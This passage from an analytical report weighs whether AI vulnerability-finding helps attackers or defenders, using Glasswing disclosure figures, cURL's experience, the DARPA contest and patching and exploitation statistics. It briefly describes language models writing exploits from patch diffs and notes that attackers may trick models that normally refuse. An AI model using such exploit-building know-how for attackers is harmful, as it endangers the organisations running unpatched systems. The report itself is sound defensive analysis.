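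This evidence doesn't directly show how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, because attackers don't report the flaws they find. If criminals and researchers run the same models with similar requests, they probably find more of the same flaws than they did when RAND studied the question. State hacking teams with their own tools and methods may still find different flaws.

Overlap also creates a risk that the simple calculation leaves out. If other people are likely to find a reported flaw within days, it may not stay secret until the patch is ready. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Tom's Hardware reported that the Linux project now treats such bugs as public from the start and has people send them directly to the maintainers of the affected code.

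With less time to prepare a patch, defenders fix fewer flaws before attackers use them. In the example, raising the overlap to three-quarters reduced the attackers' usable flaws from 27.5 to about 16, assuming defenders still fixed 90% of their finds in time. If the shorter warning cut that share to 50%, attackers would have about 31 usable flaws, more than before the overlap increased. The net effect of similar tools therefore depends on whether defenders can still fix flaws quickly enough.

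### What do experts expect?

Finding flaws is only one part of an attack, and broader assessments are less clear about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, and face less bureaucracy, but defenders decide how their systems are built and can prepare to recover from an attack. He added 48 claims by other scholars about the nature of cyber conflict, and considered how AI at different skill levels would affect each point. He identified 44 likely effects, but they do not settle which side benefits overall, since AI strengthens some advantages, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged. Lohn calls his individual judgements preliminary.

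In a September 2025 report by Caleb Withers, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that AI had so far benefited defenders by letting them respond to new threats quickly and at scale, but that future models could give attackers disproportionate power. CNAS still described AI's ability to carry out complex attacks by itself as nascent. OpenAI's Astra, released about a year later, is the kind of model CNAS was worried about.

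In a June 2026 assessment, the National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term, because AI speeds up their work more than defenders'. In the longer term, they think AI could give defenders a lasting advantage. A hospital, for example, could have software that constantly checks its machines for flaws and repairs them. This would work better the more the hospital can see of its own network, and an intruder would struggle to get the same view.

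That forecast resembles the repeated version of the example, in which attackers do best in the year strong tools first arrive and defenders then work through the backlog of flaws. The example does not independently support the forecast, because it assumes that defenders keep finding and repairing flaws, and the National Academies' long-term hopes depend on investment in that same work. The National Academies also acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI adds to attack or defence, so their forecast is an expert judgement.

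If attackers do benefit first, temporarily restricting the strongest models could protect people during the worst period. The National Academies consider this possible, but they doubt that restrictions can last, because capable models spread through open-weight releases and foreign developers. The usefulness of the delay would then depend on who can use the models in the meantime. Defenders with access can start on the backlog before attackers have equally good tools, but if the restrictions delay defenders too, the backlog will still be there when the tools spread.

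## How much has AI flaw-finding helped defenders so far?

Project Glasswing gave some defenders an early start on the backlog. Anthropic gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview and also used its models to scan open-source programs itself. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

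Outsiders cannot check how many of these flaws the firms have repaired, because the firms patch their own products privately. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the project's figures, points out that only fixes to open-source software leave a public record.

### From suspicion to patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes that record as a dashboard. Each finding begins as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the people who maintain the project's code. Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. The table gives the totals for November 2, 2026.

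| Stage | Findings | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
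| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, 31% reached a maintainer. Some of the others were already known, and some are waiting because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report them. Dividing the 5,087 reports by the confirmed flaws would give 85%, but that overstates the share because most of the reports never went through review.

The last row counts fixes that maintainers released after Anthropic sent a report, whether or not they replied, so it may include fixes they would have made anyway. It leaves out any fixes that Anthropic has not noticed, and it doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

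The share of reports with a patch has doubled since the dashboard opened. Coopersmith (2026), in a message to a security mailing list titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reports and 97 patches (6%) on May 22, when many of the reports were only weeks old. By November, all of those reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches recorded by then were for those reports, fewer than 40% of them would have had a known patch.

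In the earlier example with 100 flaws, equal progress in a single round of searching helped defenders only if they fixed more than half of their finds in time. Open-source maintainers may be fixing too few to meet that threshold. The comparison is loose, because a fix in the example is in time if it arrives before an attacker does, and five months may be soon enough for a flaw that nobody else finds.

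### Why maintainers asked for fewer reports

The outside firms were the first bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates in October, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

The maintainers, many of them volunteers, were the next bottleneck. For every report, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers had told the company that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report more slowly so they could design patches for the flaws already reported.

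Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says much of the difference arises because a company's engineers can change their own code directly, while an open-source repair usually depends on private reporting and a volunteer's spare time.

While a finding waits to be reported, somebody else may find the same flaw. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He had calculated in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace so far. That figure is rough, because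 many candidates will not survive review.

In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a service that lets open-source projects request reports directly from its models, with no human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service shortens the wait for outside firms to review reports by leaving that work to the maintainers, so it offers little to a project that was already overloaded.

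The bottleneck also affects how much a restriction would hurt defenders. A maintainer with 40 unread reports gains little from a model that finds a 41st flaw, and so would lose little at first if the model's developer blocked flaw-finding. Blocking help with sorting reports or writing patches would hurt the maintainer more. A company that owns its code and pays engineers to fix it has much more to lose from a restriction on flaw-finding.

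### VulnCheck's objections

VulnCheck's harsh assessment of the project, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. It counts 15 new fixes since September, a period in which Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings.

The figure of 217 comes from a separate list, Anthropic's ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry has a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that the company has not altered them. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides them into 217 fixed, 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

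The fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, almost the same as the dashboard's 5,087 reports. The two counts therefore differ only in how many of Anthropic's reports led to a patch.

Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch to publish the details, and the ledger seems to mark a finding as fixed only once those details are public. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, and the ledger still listed only 217 fixes on November 2, more than 45 days later, so the wait cannot explain the whole gap.

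Other evidence suggests that 217 is too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs, the public identification numbers for flaws, to Anthropic's work. According to the dashboard, maintainers released 208 patches between September and November, but the ledger shows 15.

Garrity also points to the duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. He attributes them to delay, saying that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic holds them back. But Anthropic's ledger defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and it lists bugs already known to others as "withdrawn". The duplicates are therefore not evidence that outsiders found the same flaws. They do suggest wasted effort, since Anthropic had already reported many of them to maintainers.

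His doubts about the 94.2% accuracy rate are better founded. The rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe, so accuracy may be lower among the rest. The rate also counts a finding as correct if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The models overrate severity as well. According to Garrity, of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%.

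### What cURL's maintainers found in 50 reports

The cURL project, which develops a file-transfer program, has published its verdict on every flaw that Anthropic's models reported in two scans. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), written by the project's leader, describes the first scan. The report from Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, cURL's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms about shortcomings that the documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty further bugs, with barely any mistakes.

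cURL was a hard target. Its developers had tested the code with automated tools for years, and other AI products had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had the easier bugs to find. He still saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than they were, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

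In November cURL received 45 more reports through OSS Scanner. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five described low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 described ordinary bugs, three did not describe a bug, and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck had cited an interim count, in which cURL had rejected 19 of 34 reports and had yet to assess nine.

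Of the scanner's 45 reports, 40 wrongly claimed a vulnerability, but only four gave the maintainers nothing to fix. Reporting an ordinary bug as a vulnerability still creates extra work, because maintainers have to do a security assessment that the bug wouldn't otherwise need. cURL had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted a few more of the reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

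The AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws that plagued cURL until January have almost disappeared. Stenberg writes that the project received hundreds of reports within a few months, that AI played some part in every one, and that the difficulty now is the number of good reports. By November, cURL had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. Some vulnerabilities are counted in both totals. AI has evidently helped people find far more of cURL's flaws than before.

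The work has also exhausted cURL's main maintainers. Since October 26 the project has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

It is harder to say how often AI models raise false alarms in general. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of this that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built from 14,822 pieces of code. Some of the code is vulnerable, and some looks dangerous but is safe because of a protection that the model has to notice. One set of tasks uses two versions of a program that differ slightly, and an attacker could exploit only one of them. Another set varies what surrounds the code, such as a network rule that blocks an attack the code alone would allow.

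Twelve models judged the code in a single pass and, according to Pogorelec, raised many false alarms. But AWS had left out the samples models classified easily, so an error rate from this test would overstate the rate in ordinary work. A system like Mozilla's, which discards any suspected flaw it cannot reproduce, would also catch many of the mistakes a model makes in a single pass.

### Can AI write the patches?

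If models could also write reliable patches, maintainers would need less time for each flaw. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Seven teams, selected from 42, built systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching for flaws and repairing them. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

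The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of them by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training. A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed it. The organisers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs, which made it harder to score with a patch that blocked only one input.

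Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* gave lower shares, 77% and 61%, because it assumed there were 70 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the number to 63. These shares count a flaw if any of the seven systems found or patched it, so they overstate what a user could expect from one system.

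The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

According to Carney's scoreboard, the share of correct submissions ranged from 43% to 95% across teams. Theori, which came third and won $1.5 million, got 44% right. Under the rules, a team that got half of its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its points. Wrong submissions would be a bigger problem for maintainers, who would have to read them.

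A patch could also pass the contest's tests and still cause problems later. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet set a stricter standard at the software company 1Password in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws in real software, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's other behaviour intact.

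Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake. The test covered only six flaws, all complex, and the models may do better on simpler ones. Some of OSS Scanner's proposed patches for cURL were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves.

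### Who gets the most flaws fixed?

Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Part of the increase may come from better testing software around the model. Mozilla also had its own engineers to check the findings and change the code, while most outside projects can't handle nearly that many flaws.

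Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in the DARPA contest, reports flaws to other people's projects. Its dashboard lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 fixes await a decision. The remaining 1,357 are labelled "reported + confirmed", but the total includes reports closed during sorting, so some may not have been real bugs. Many of the bugs come with a proposed fix, which may partly explain why a higher share has been repaired than for Glasswing.

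KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search, which has produced 120 findings in 15 open-source projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The site attributes this to checking every finding before reporting it, and accepts that this limits how many flaws it can report. The small number of reports per project probably helps too.

| Programme | Flaws reported or found | Fixed | Who decides on the fix |
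|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source part | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | Maintainers of 680 projects |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 (23%) | Maintainers of up to 70 projects |
| KIberblick | 120 | about 96 (80%) | Maintainers of 15 projects |
| Firefox 150 | not given | 271 | Mozilla |
| AI Cyber Challenge | 54 of 63 planted flaws | 43 (68% of those planted) | Contest organisers, by testing |

The percentages are not a ranking of the AI systems, because each programme searched different software and some reports are much more recent than others. KIberblick's 80% came from eight reports per project, while cURL alone received 45 from Anthropic in one email.

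Large software companies are releasing more patches as well. Microsoft published 172 new vulnerabilities in its October 2025 update, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025), and 418 in its update ten months later, according to Marinho's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (2026). Neither figure shows how many of the flaws AI found, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same products. More patches also mean more work for the customers who install them.

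### Has any of this prevented attacks?

These programmes count flaws and repairs, but such counts cannot measure how many attacks the repairs prevented. One repair may also matter more than hundreds of others. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge security certificates. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. A patch now exists, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the flaw.

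Records of real attacks are hard to interpret for the same reason. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws in time.

Software in general shows a similar pattern. Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that recorded flaws had risen steeply in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited was no higher than the year before. Attackers may simply have had enough older flaws to use. Mosk's comparison of Glasswing firms with Chinese ones leaves the same uncertainty.

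A randomised trial could measure the effect directly. Suppose a health insurer recruits 1,300 clinics and divides them into three equal groups by lottery. The first group gets an AI model that searches its systems for flaws, along with engineers who install the fixes. The second gets only the engineers and their usual tools. The third carries on as before and gets the full service a year later. The insurer would not be hiding known flaws from the third group, because nobody would have searched its systems yet.

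After a year, researchers would compare how many clinics in each group had suffered a break-in. They would need to count break-ins using insurance claims, ransom demands and stolen records offered for sale, because clinics with better tools would also notice more intruders. If the service cut the yearly break-in rate from 10% to 5%, about 430 clinics per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 10% to 8% with the same probability would take about 3,200 per group.

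The same trial would be harder to run on open-source projects, because attackers exploit few of their flaws. If attackers exploited a flaw in 1% of projects each year, researchers would need about 4,700 projects in each group to detect a halving of that rate. Anthropic has so far reported flaws to only 680 projects.

Attackers who fail to break into one clinic might also move on to another. The protected clinics would then look safer even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. To check for this, the insurer could give the service to every clinic in some regions and none in others, and compare the regional totals, though this would require more clinics.

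The second group is the most useful for judging restrictions because its clinics have engineers but no AI model, much like a security team whose model refuses to help. If they suffered as few break-ins as the first group, the benefit would have come from the engineers, and losing the model would have done little harm.

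## Can flaws be patched before attackers use them?

Cyber harm is patchable only if a fix to a program's source code reaches the machines running the program before attackers learn to exploit the flaw.

### From the source code to the clinic

Users can't install a patch until the software's developer releases one. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that companies fixed 96.9% of the flaws the team reported within that limit, counting occasional extensions. The paper concluded in 2025 that most systems were exposed for reasons other than developers being slow to write fixes, though overloaded volunteer projects may now be an exception.

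Some fixes have to pass through a second company. After OpenSSL's developers corrected Heartbleed in 2014, people who ran ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly. But makers of industrial control systems and network firewalls had built the same web servers into their products. Each maker had to take the new version, rebuild the product's internal software, test it and send it out, which took weeks. Products whose makers had gone out of business never got the fix.

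After a vendor releases a patch, customers still have to install it. A hospital, for example, has to find out which of its machines run the affected version, test that the update breaks nothing, and choose a time to restart them. The telecoms company Verizon measures this process as a whole in its yearly study of data breaches, using a catalogue of flaws attackers have already exploited, which the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, maintains. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to patch one of these flaws fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%.

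Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of nine days to patch, based on much the same research. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records, and Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. If a clinic with 20 computers patches half of them within nine days and the last one on day 43, the median is about nine days, but an attacker has a way in for 43 days.

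Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no prospect of a fix soon. Qualys, which sells tools for this work, found that organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number they had to close had grown almost eightfold in four years.

In June 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies much shorter deadlines for fixing the most dangerous flaws. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

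### What a patch gives away

Attackers who compare the old and new versions of a program, as in the clinic example, may have only a few dozen lines to study instead of a million. They still have to work out which input reaches the faulty code and how to use the error to take control of the machine. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 study in which turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average.

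Language models can do much of that work. The paper describes a researcher who had GPT-4 analyse the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and write a working proof of concept. One of the paper's authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the flaws' public descriptions and the code's change history. Both models are now far behind the best ones.

A patch can also lead attackers to similar flaws that it doesn't fix. In July 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software for organisations. Days later, Chinese state hackers began attacking a similar flaw that had no patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited SharePoint before Microsoft released patches late that month, and three more did so afterwards.

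In early 2026, an AI agent from a firm called Hacktron AI found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. According to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on Google's research, one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. The discovery protected only the customers who patched in those first days, and it exposed the others to attack.

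Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to n-days. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for new flaws.

The amount of exploit code online is a poor guide to how much AI has helped. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws numbered in 2025, but much of the AI-written code did not work or was fake. According to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), when VulnCheck's researchers reject a posting on the code-sharing site GitHub, it is usually because the posting contains no exploit code.

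### How soon do attacks begin?

Measurements of the time to exploitation differ widely, largely because they start from different events. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) measures from when a flaw's public record appears. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an average from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, for the timing of the first attack relative to the patch's release. Cornelißen relays a third figure, from the security company CrowdStrike, measured from the publication of a proof of concept.

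| Measured by | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026 | Time from the public record to evidence of exploitation, for flaws that attackers used |
| VulnCheck | 28.9% in 2025 and 23.4% in the first half of 2026 | Share of those flaws exploited on or before the day the record appeared |
| Mandiant | Mean of about −7 days in 2025 | Time from the patch to the first exploitation |
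| CrowdStrike | 88% within 48 hours | Time from a public proof of concept to the attack, for attacks where one existed |

Mandiant's figure is negative because attackers used many of the flaws before a patch existed. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch. A mean can combine two very different groups. Suppose attackers first use seven flaws 25 days before their patches and three flaws 35 days after. The mean is −7 days, although no flaw was first used a week before its patch. Prompt patching would still protect a clinic from the three flaws used after their patches, but it could not have prevented the first attacks with the other seven.

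Google tracked 90 zero-days among the flaws disclosed in 2025, and later counted 127 flaws that were disclosed and exploited that year. If the two counts cover the same flaws, about 70% of the exploited flaws were zero-days, which would largely explain a negative average. Attackers never use most flaws, so this would not mean that they reach most flaws before defenders do.

VulnCheck's median of 80 days before exploitation is misleading in the other direction, because comparing it with Verizon's 43 days for patching makes it seem that defenders have plenty of time. Nearly a quarter of VulnCheck's exploited flaws were in use by the day of publication. Verizon also measured patching of flaws that had reached CISA's catalogue, so attackers had used them at some point, often before the organisation finished patching.

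The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 is weaker evidence of faster attackers than it seems. Attackers were using about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, almost the same number as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The shorter median probably comes from flaws that attackers started using after the first month. A rise in the number of new flaws can also lower the median without anybody working faster, because more of the flaws available to attackers are recent. All these figures depend on when somebody noticed an attack, and a careful spy may have been using a flaw for months by then.

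### Twice as many flaws

VulnCheck's count of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The count has exceeded forecasts. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a revised estimate of roughly 66,000, already 46% above the original.

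VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, doubling the total number of flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 would double the number exploited from 700 to 1,400.

The table compares VulnCheck's additions to its catalogue of exploited flaws with totals from CVE.ICU, a site that counts recorded flaws slightly differently.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
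|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 |
| Flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list | 884 | 1,363 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of recorded ones | 1.8% | 1.4% |

So the share of flaws that were exploited fell between the two years. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a similar decline, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. If the share had stayed at 1.8%, about 1,790 of the flaws in the 2026 total would have been exploited. The actual number was lower, but with seven weeks of 2026 left, it was already 54% higher than in all of 2025.

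Most of that increase came after June. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 2.7 a day. If its November count follows the same rules, it listed another 868 by November 13, or about 6.4 a day. Garrity's judgement that AI flaw-finding had a real but modest effect was based only on data from the first half.

Better reporting may explain part of the rise. VulnCheck's list also includes flaws recorded in earlier years, so its ratio is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* put that chance at about 1% for flaws published in 2025; attackers used 422 of them before the year ended. But Google's stricter count also rose, with 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025.

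Attackers do not seem more likely to use flaws found with AI than other flaws. Garrity checked 1,061 AI-found flaws against VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws and found 14 matches, or 1.3%.

A clinic could ignore nearly 99% of recorded flaws if it knew which ones attackers would choose. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering evidence of attacks, the machine's exposure and the likely effect on the business as well as a flaw's severity score. But evidence of attacks appears only after they have begun. In Qualys's records for 2025, organisations had patched only 12.1% of cases before CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6% a year earlier.

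### Systems that get patches late or never

Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and open valves, often work day and night, so their operators may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to install a patch. A hospital usually can't alter the software in a scanner or an infusion pump, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to test and approve an update. Both kinds of equipment can stay in service long after their software has become obsolete.

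When a manufacturer abandons a product, nobody is left to patch it. In the first half of 2026, CISA issued a directive on network equipment that manufacturers no longer support. Owners can disconnect or replace these devices, but a small business may not know that support has ended.

Patching a firewall, router or other device at the edge of a network closes the way in but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. These devices face the internet directly, and Kutscher says many have too little storage to run ordinary security tools. Spies have installed a hidden program called Brickstorm on them that can survive a restart and the usual clean-up. In some cases it has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep activity logs for only 90.

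An ordinary server can go unpatched because nobody remembers it exists. On March 6, 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Staff at the credit agency Equifax began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on May 13, and Equifax didn't notice them until July 30. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's machines.

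### Organisations that fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses Equifax as an example of what it calls a trailing-edge organisation, one that depends on old software, employs too few security staff and installs patches late. Such organisations are common. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

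The paper argues that many of these organisations have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth an attacker's time. Skilled criminals are scarce, and they risk arrest. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs $5,000 in labour and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, so the attacker would lose money on average. If an AI model can do the same work for $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the clinic's security is the same.

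The paper predicts that AI will lower the cost of attacks by doing more of the work, make attackers harder to trace, and lead less skilled people to join in. These predictions depend on attackers being able to get models that will help them, or to trick models that normally refuse.

Defenders can use AI too, but according to the paper, its benefits probably won't reach these organisations quickly. They will gain indirectly when large suppliers use AI to write safer software. A tool that keeps track of every machine could have found Equifax's forgotten application, but somebody has to fit it to each company's network and pay to run it. Research on the offense-defense balance usually assumes that defenders respond to a growing threat by spending more, but many of these organisations don't.

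The paper argues against waiting until criminals show an interest in a company, though a company might reasonably choose to, because there won't be enough security experts to hire if many companies are hit at once. Repairs also take years, and Equifax was two years into a modernisation plan when the attackers arrived. Customers and the public bear part of the harm, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

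The paper's prediction of many more attacks has some support. In Verizon's study, 31% of breaches in the year to October 2025 began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% the year before. But Kutscher doesn't see the 2025 breaches as a direct result of AI, and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. The steeper rise in exploited flaws since June 2026 fits the prediction better, although it doesn't show which organisations attackers broke into or how much AI helped them.

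### Protection without a patch

A clinic that cannot install a patch yet may still be able to block the attack. In the invented example, a filter in front of the server could reject any picture whose stated size doesn't match its real size. The clinic could set this up in an afternoon without changing the program. Like an incomplete patch, the filter would not stop a picture that arrived by email.

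Isolation works against flaws that nobody has found yet. If the X-ray archive accepts connections only from two computers in the radiology department, an attacker on the internet cannot reach it directly. Kutscher recommends strict limits on access to the systems that manage other machines. Ransomware groups now try to destroy backups, so these should be separate from the accounts staff use every day.

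But the equipment that enforces isolation can have flaws of its own. According to Greig, 14% of the flaws exploited between January and August 2026 affected edge and security appliances. Garrity found that security tools were among the products whose flaws attackers exploited fastest.

Programmers can also prevent classes of flaws by choosing a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Java, which stops a program from writing outside the space it has set aside. In such a language, the malicious picture would have caused an error message instead of giving an attacker control. In Verizon's list of the five most common kinds of weakness in CISA's catalogue, four are memory errors of this general sort.

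But rewriting old programs is slow, and in 2025 AI models were still much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent other mistakes, such as a missing password check. A third of the flaws VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026 were in software for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. Developers write those add-ons in PHP, which already prevents most memory errors.

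### Where patches arrive in time

The table gives a judgement for each kind of system, based on who has to act before a fix takes effect. It covers flaws that defenders learn about first, since no patch can stop the first attacks with a zero-day.

| System | Who installs the fix | Does it usually arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Online services | The company that runs the service, once for all users | Yes |
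| Browsers and phones with automatic updates | The maker, over the internet | Mostly, if users restart them |
| Servers in a well-staffed organisation | Its own engineers | For most flaws, but often not for those that attackers use within days |
| Servers in a small organisation | A part-time technician, or nobody | Only if updates are automatic |
| Firewalls and other edge devices | The owner, often by interrupting the network | Often not |
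| Industrial controllers and medical devices | The maker and the operator together | Rarely, so isolation has to do most of the work |
| Abandoned products | Nobody | No |

Patching therefore works best for software whose maker can update every copy directly, and worst for controllers, medical devices and neglected servers, where attackers may be able to use a published flaw for years. The owners of these systems gain little when a model finds another flaw, and they are most at risk from a model that can turn a patch into a working exploit.

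## How large and how lasting can the damage from cyberattacks be?

Late patches matter less if the attacks that get through do only limited damage. The argument for a higher bar assumes that cyber harm is bounded, which can mean four different things:

- **Total loss:** even the worst attack costs an amount that economies can absorb.
- **Loss of life:** attacks kill few people.
- **Speed of spread:** defenders have time to react before an attack reaches most of its possible victims.
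- **Reversibility:** victims can get back what they lost.

An attack can spread widely but do limited financial damage. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm copied itself from machine to machine, locking files and demanding $300 in bitcoin to release them. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports that it spread across 150 countries. It disrupted British hospitals, but it probably cost less than a single large hurricane.

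### The costliest events since 1998

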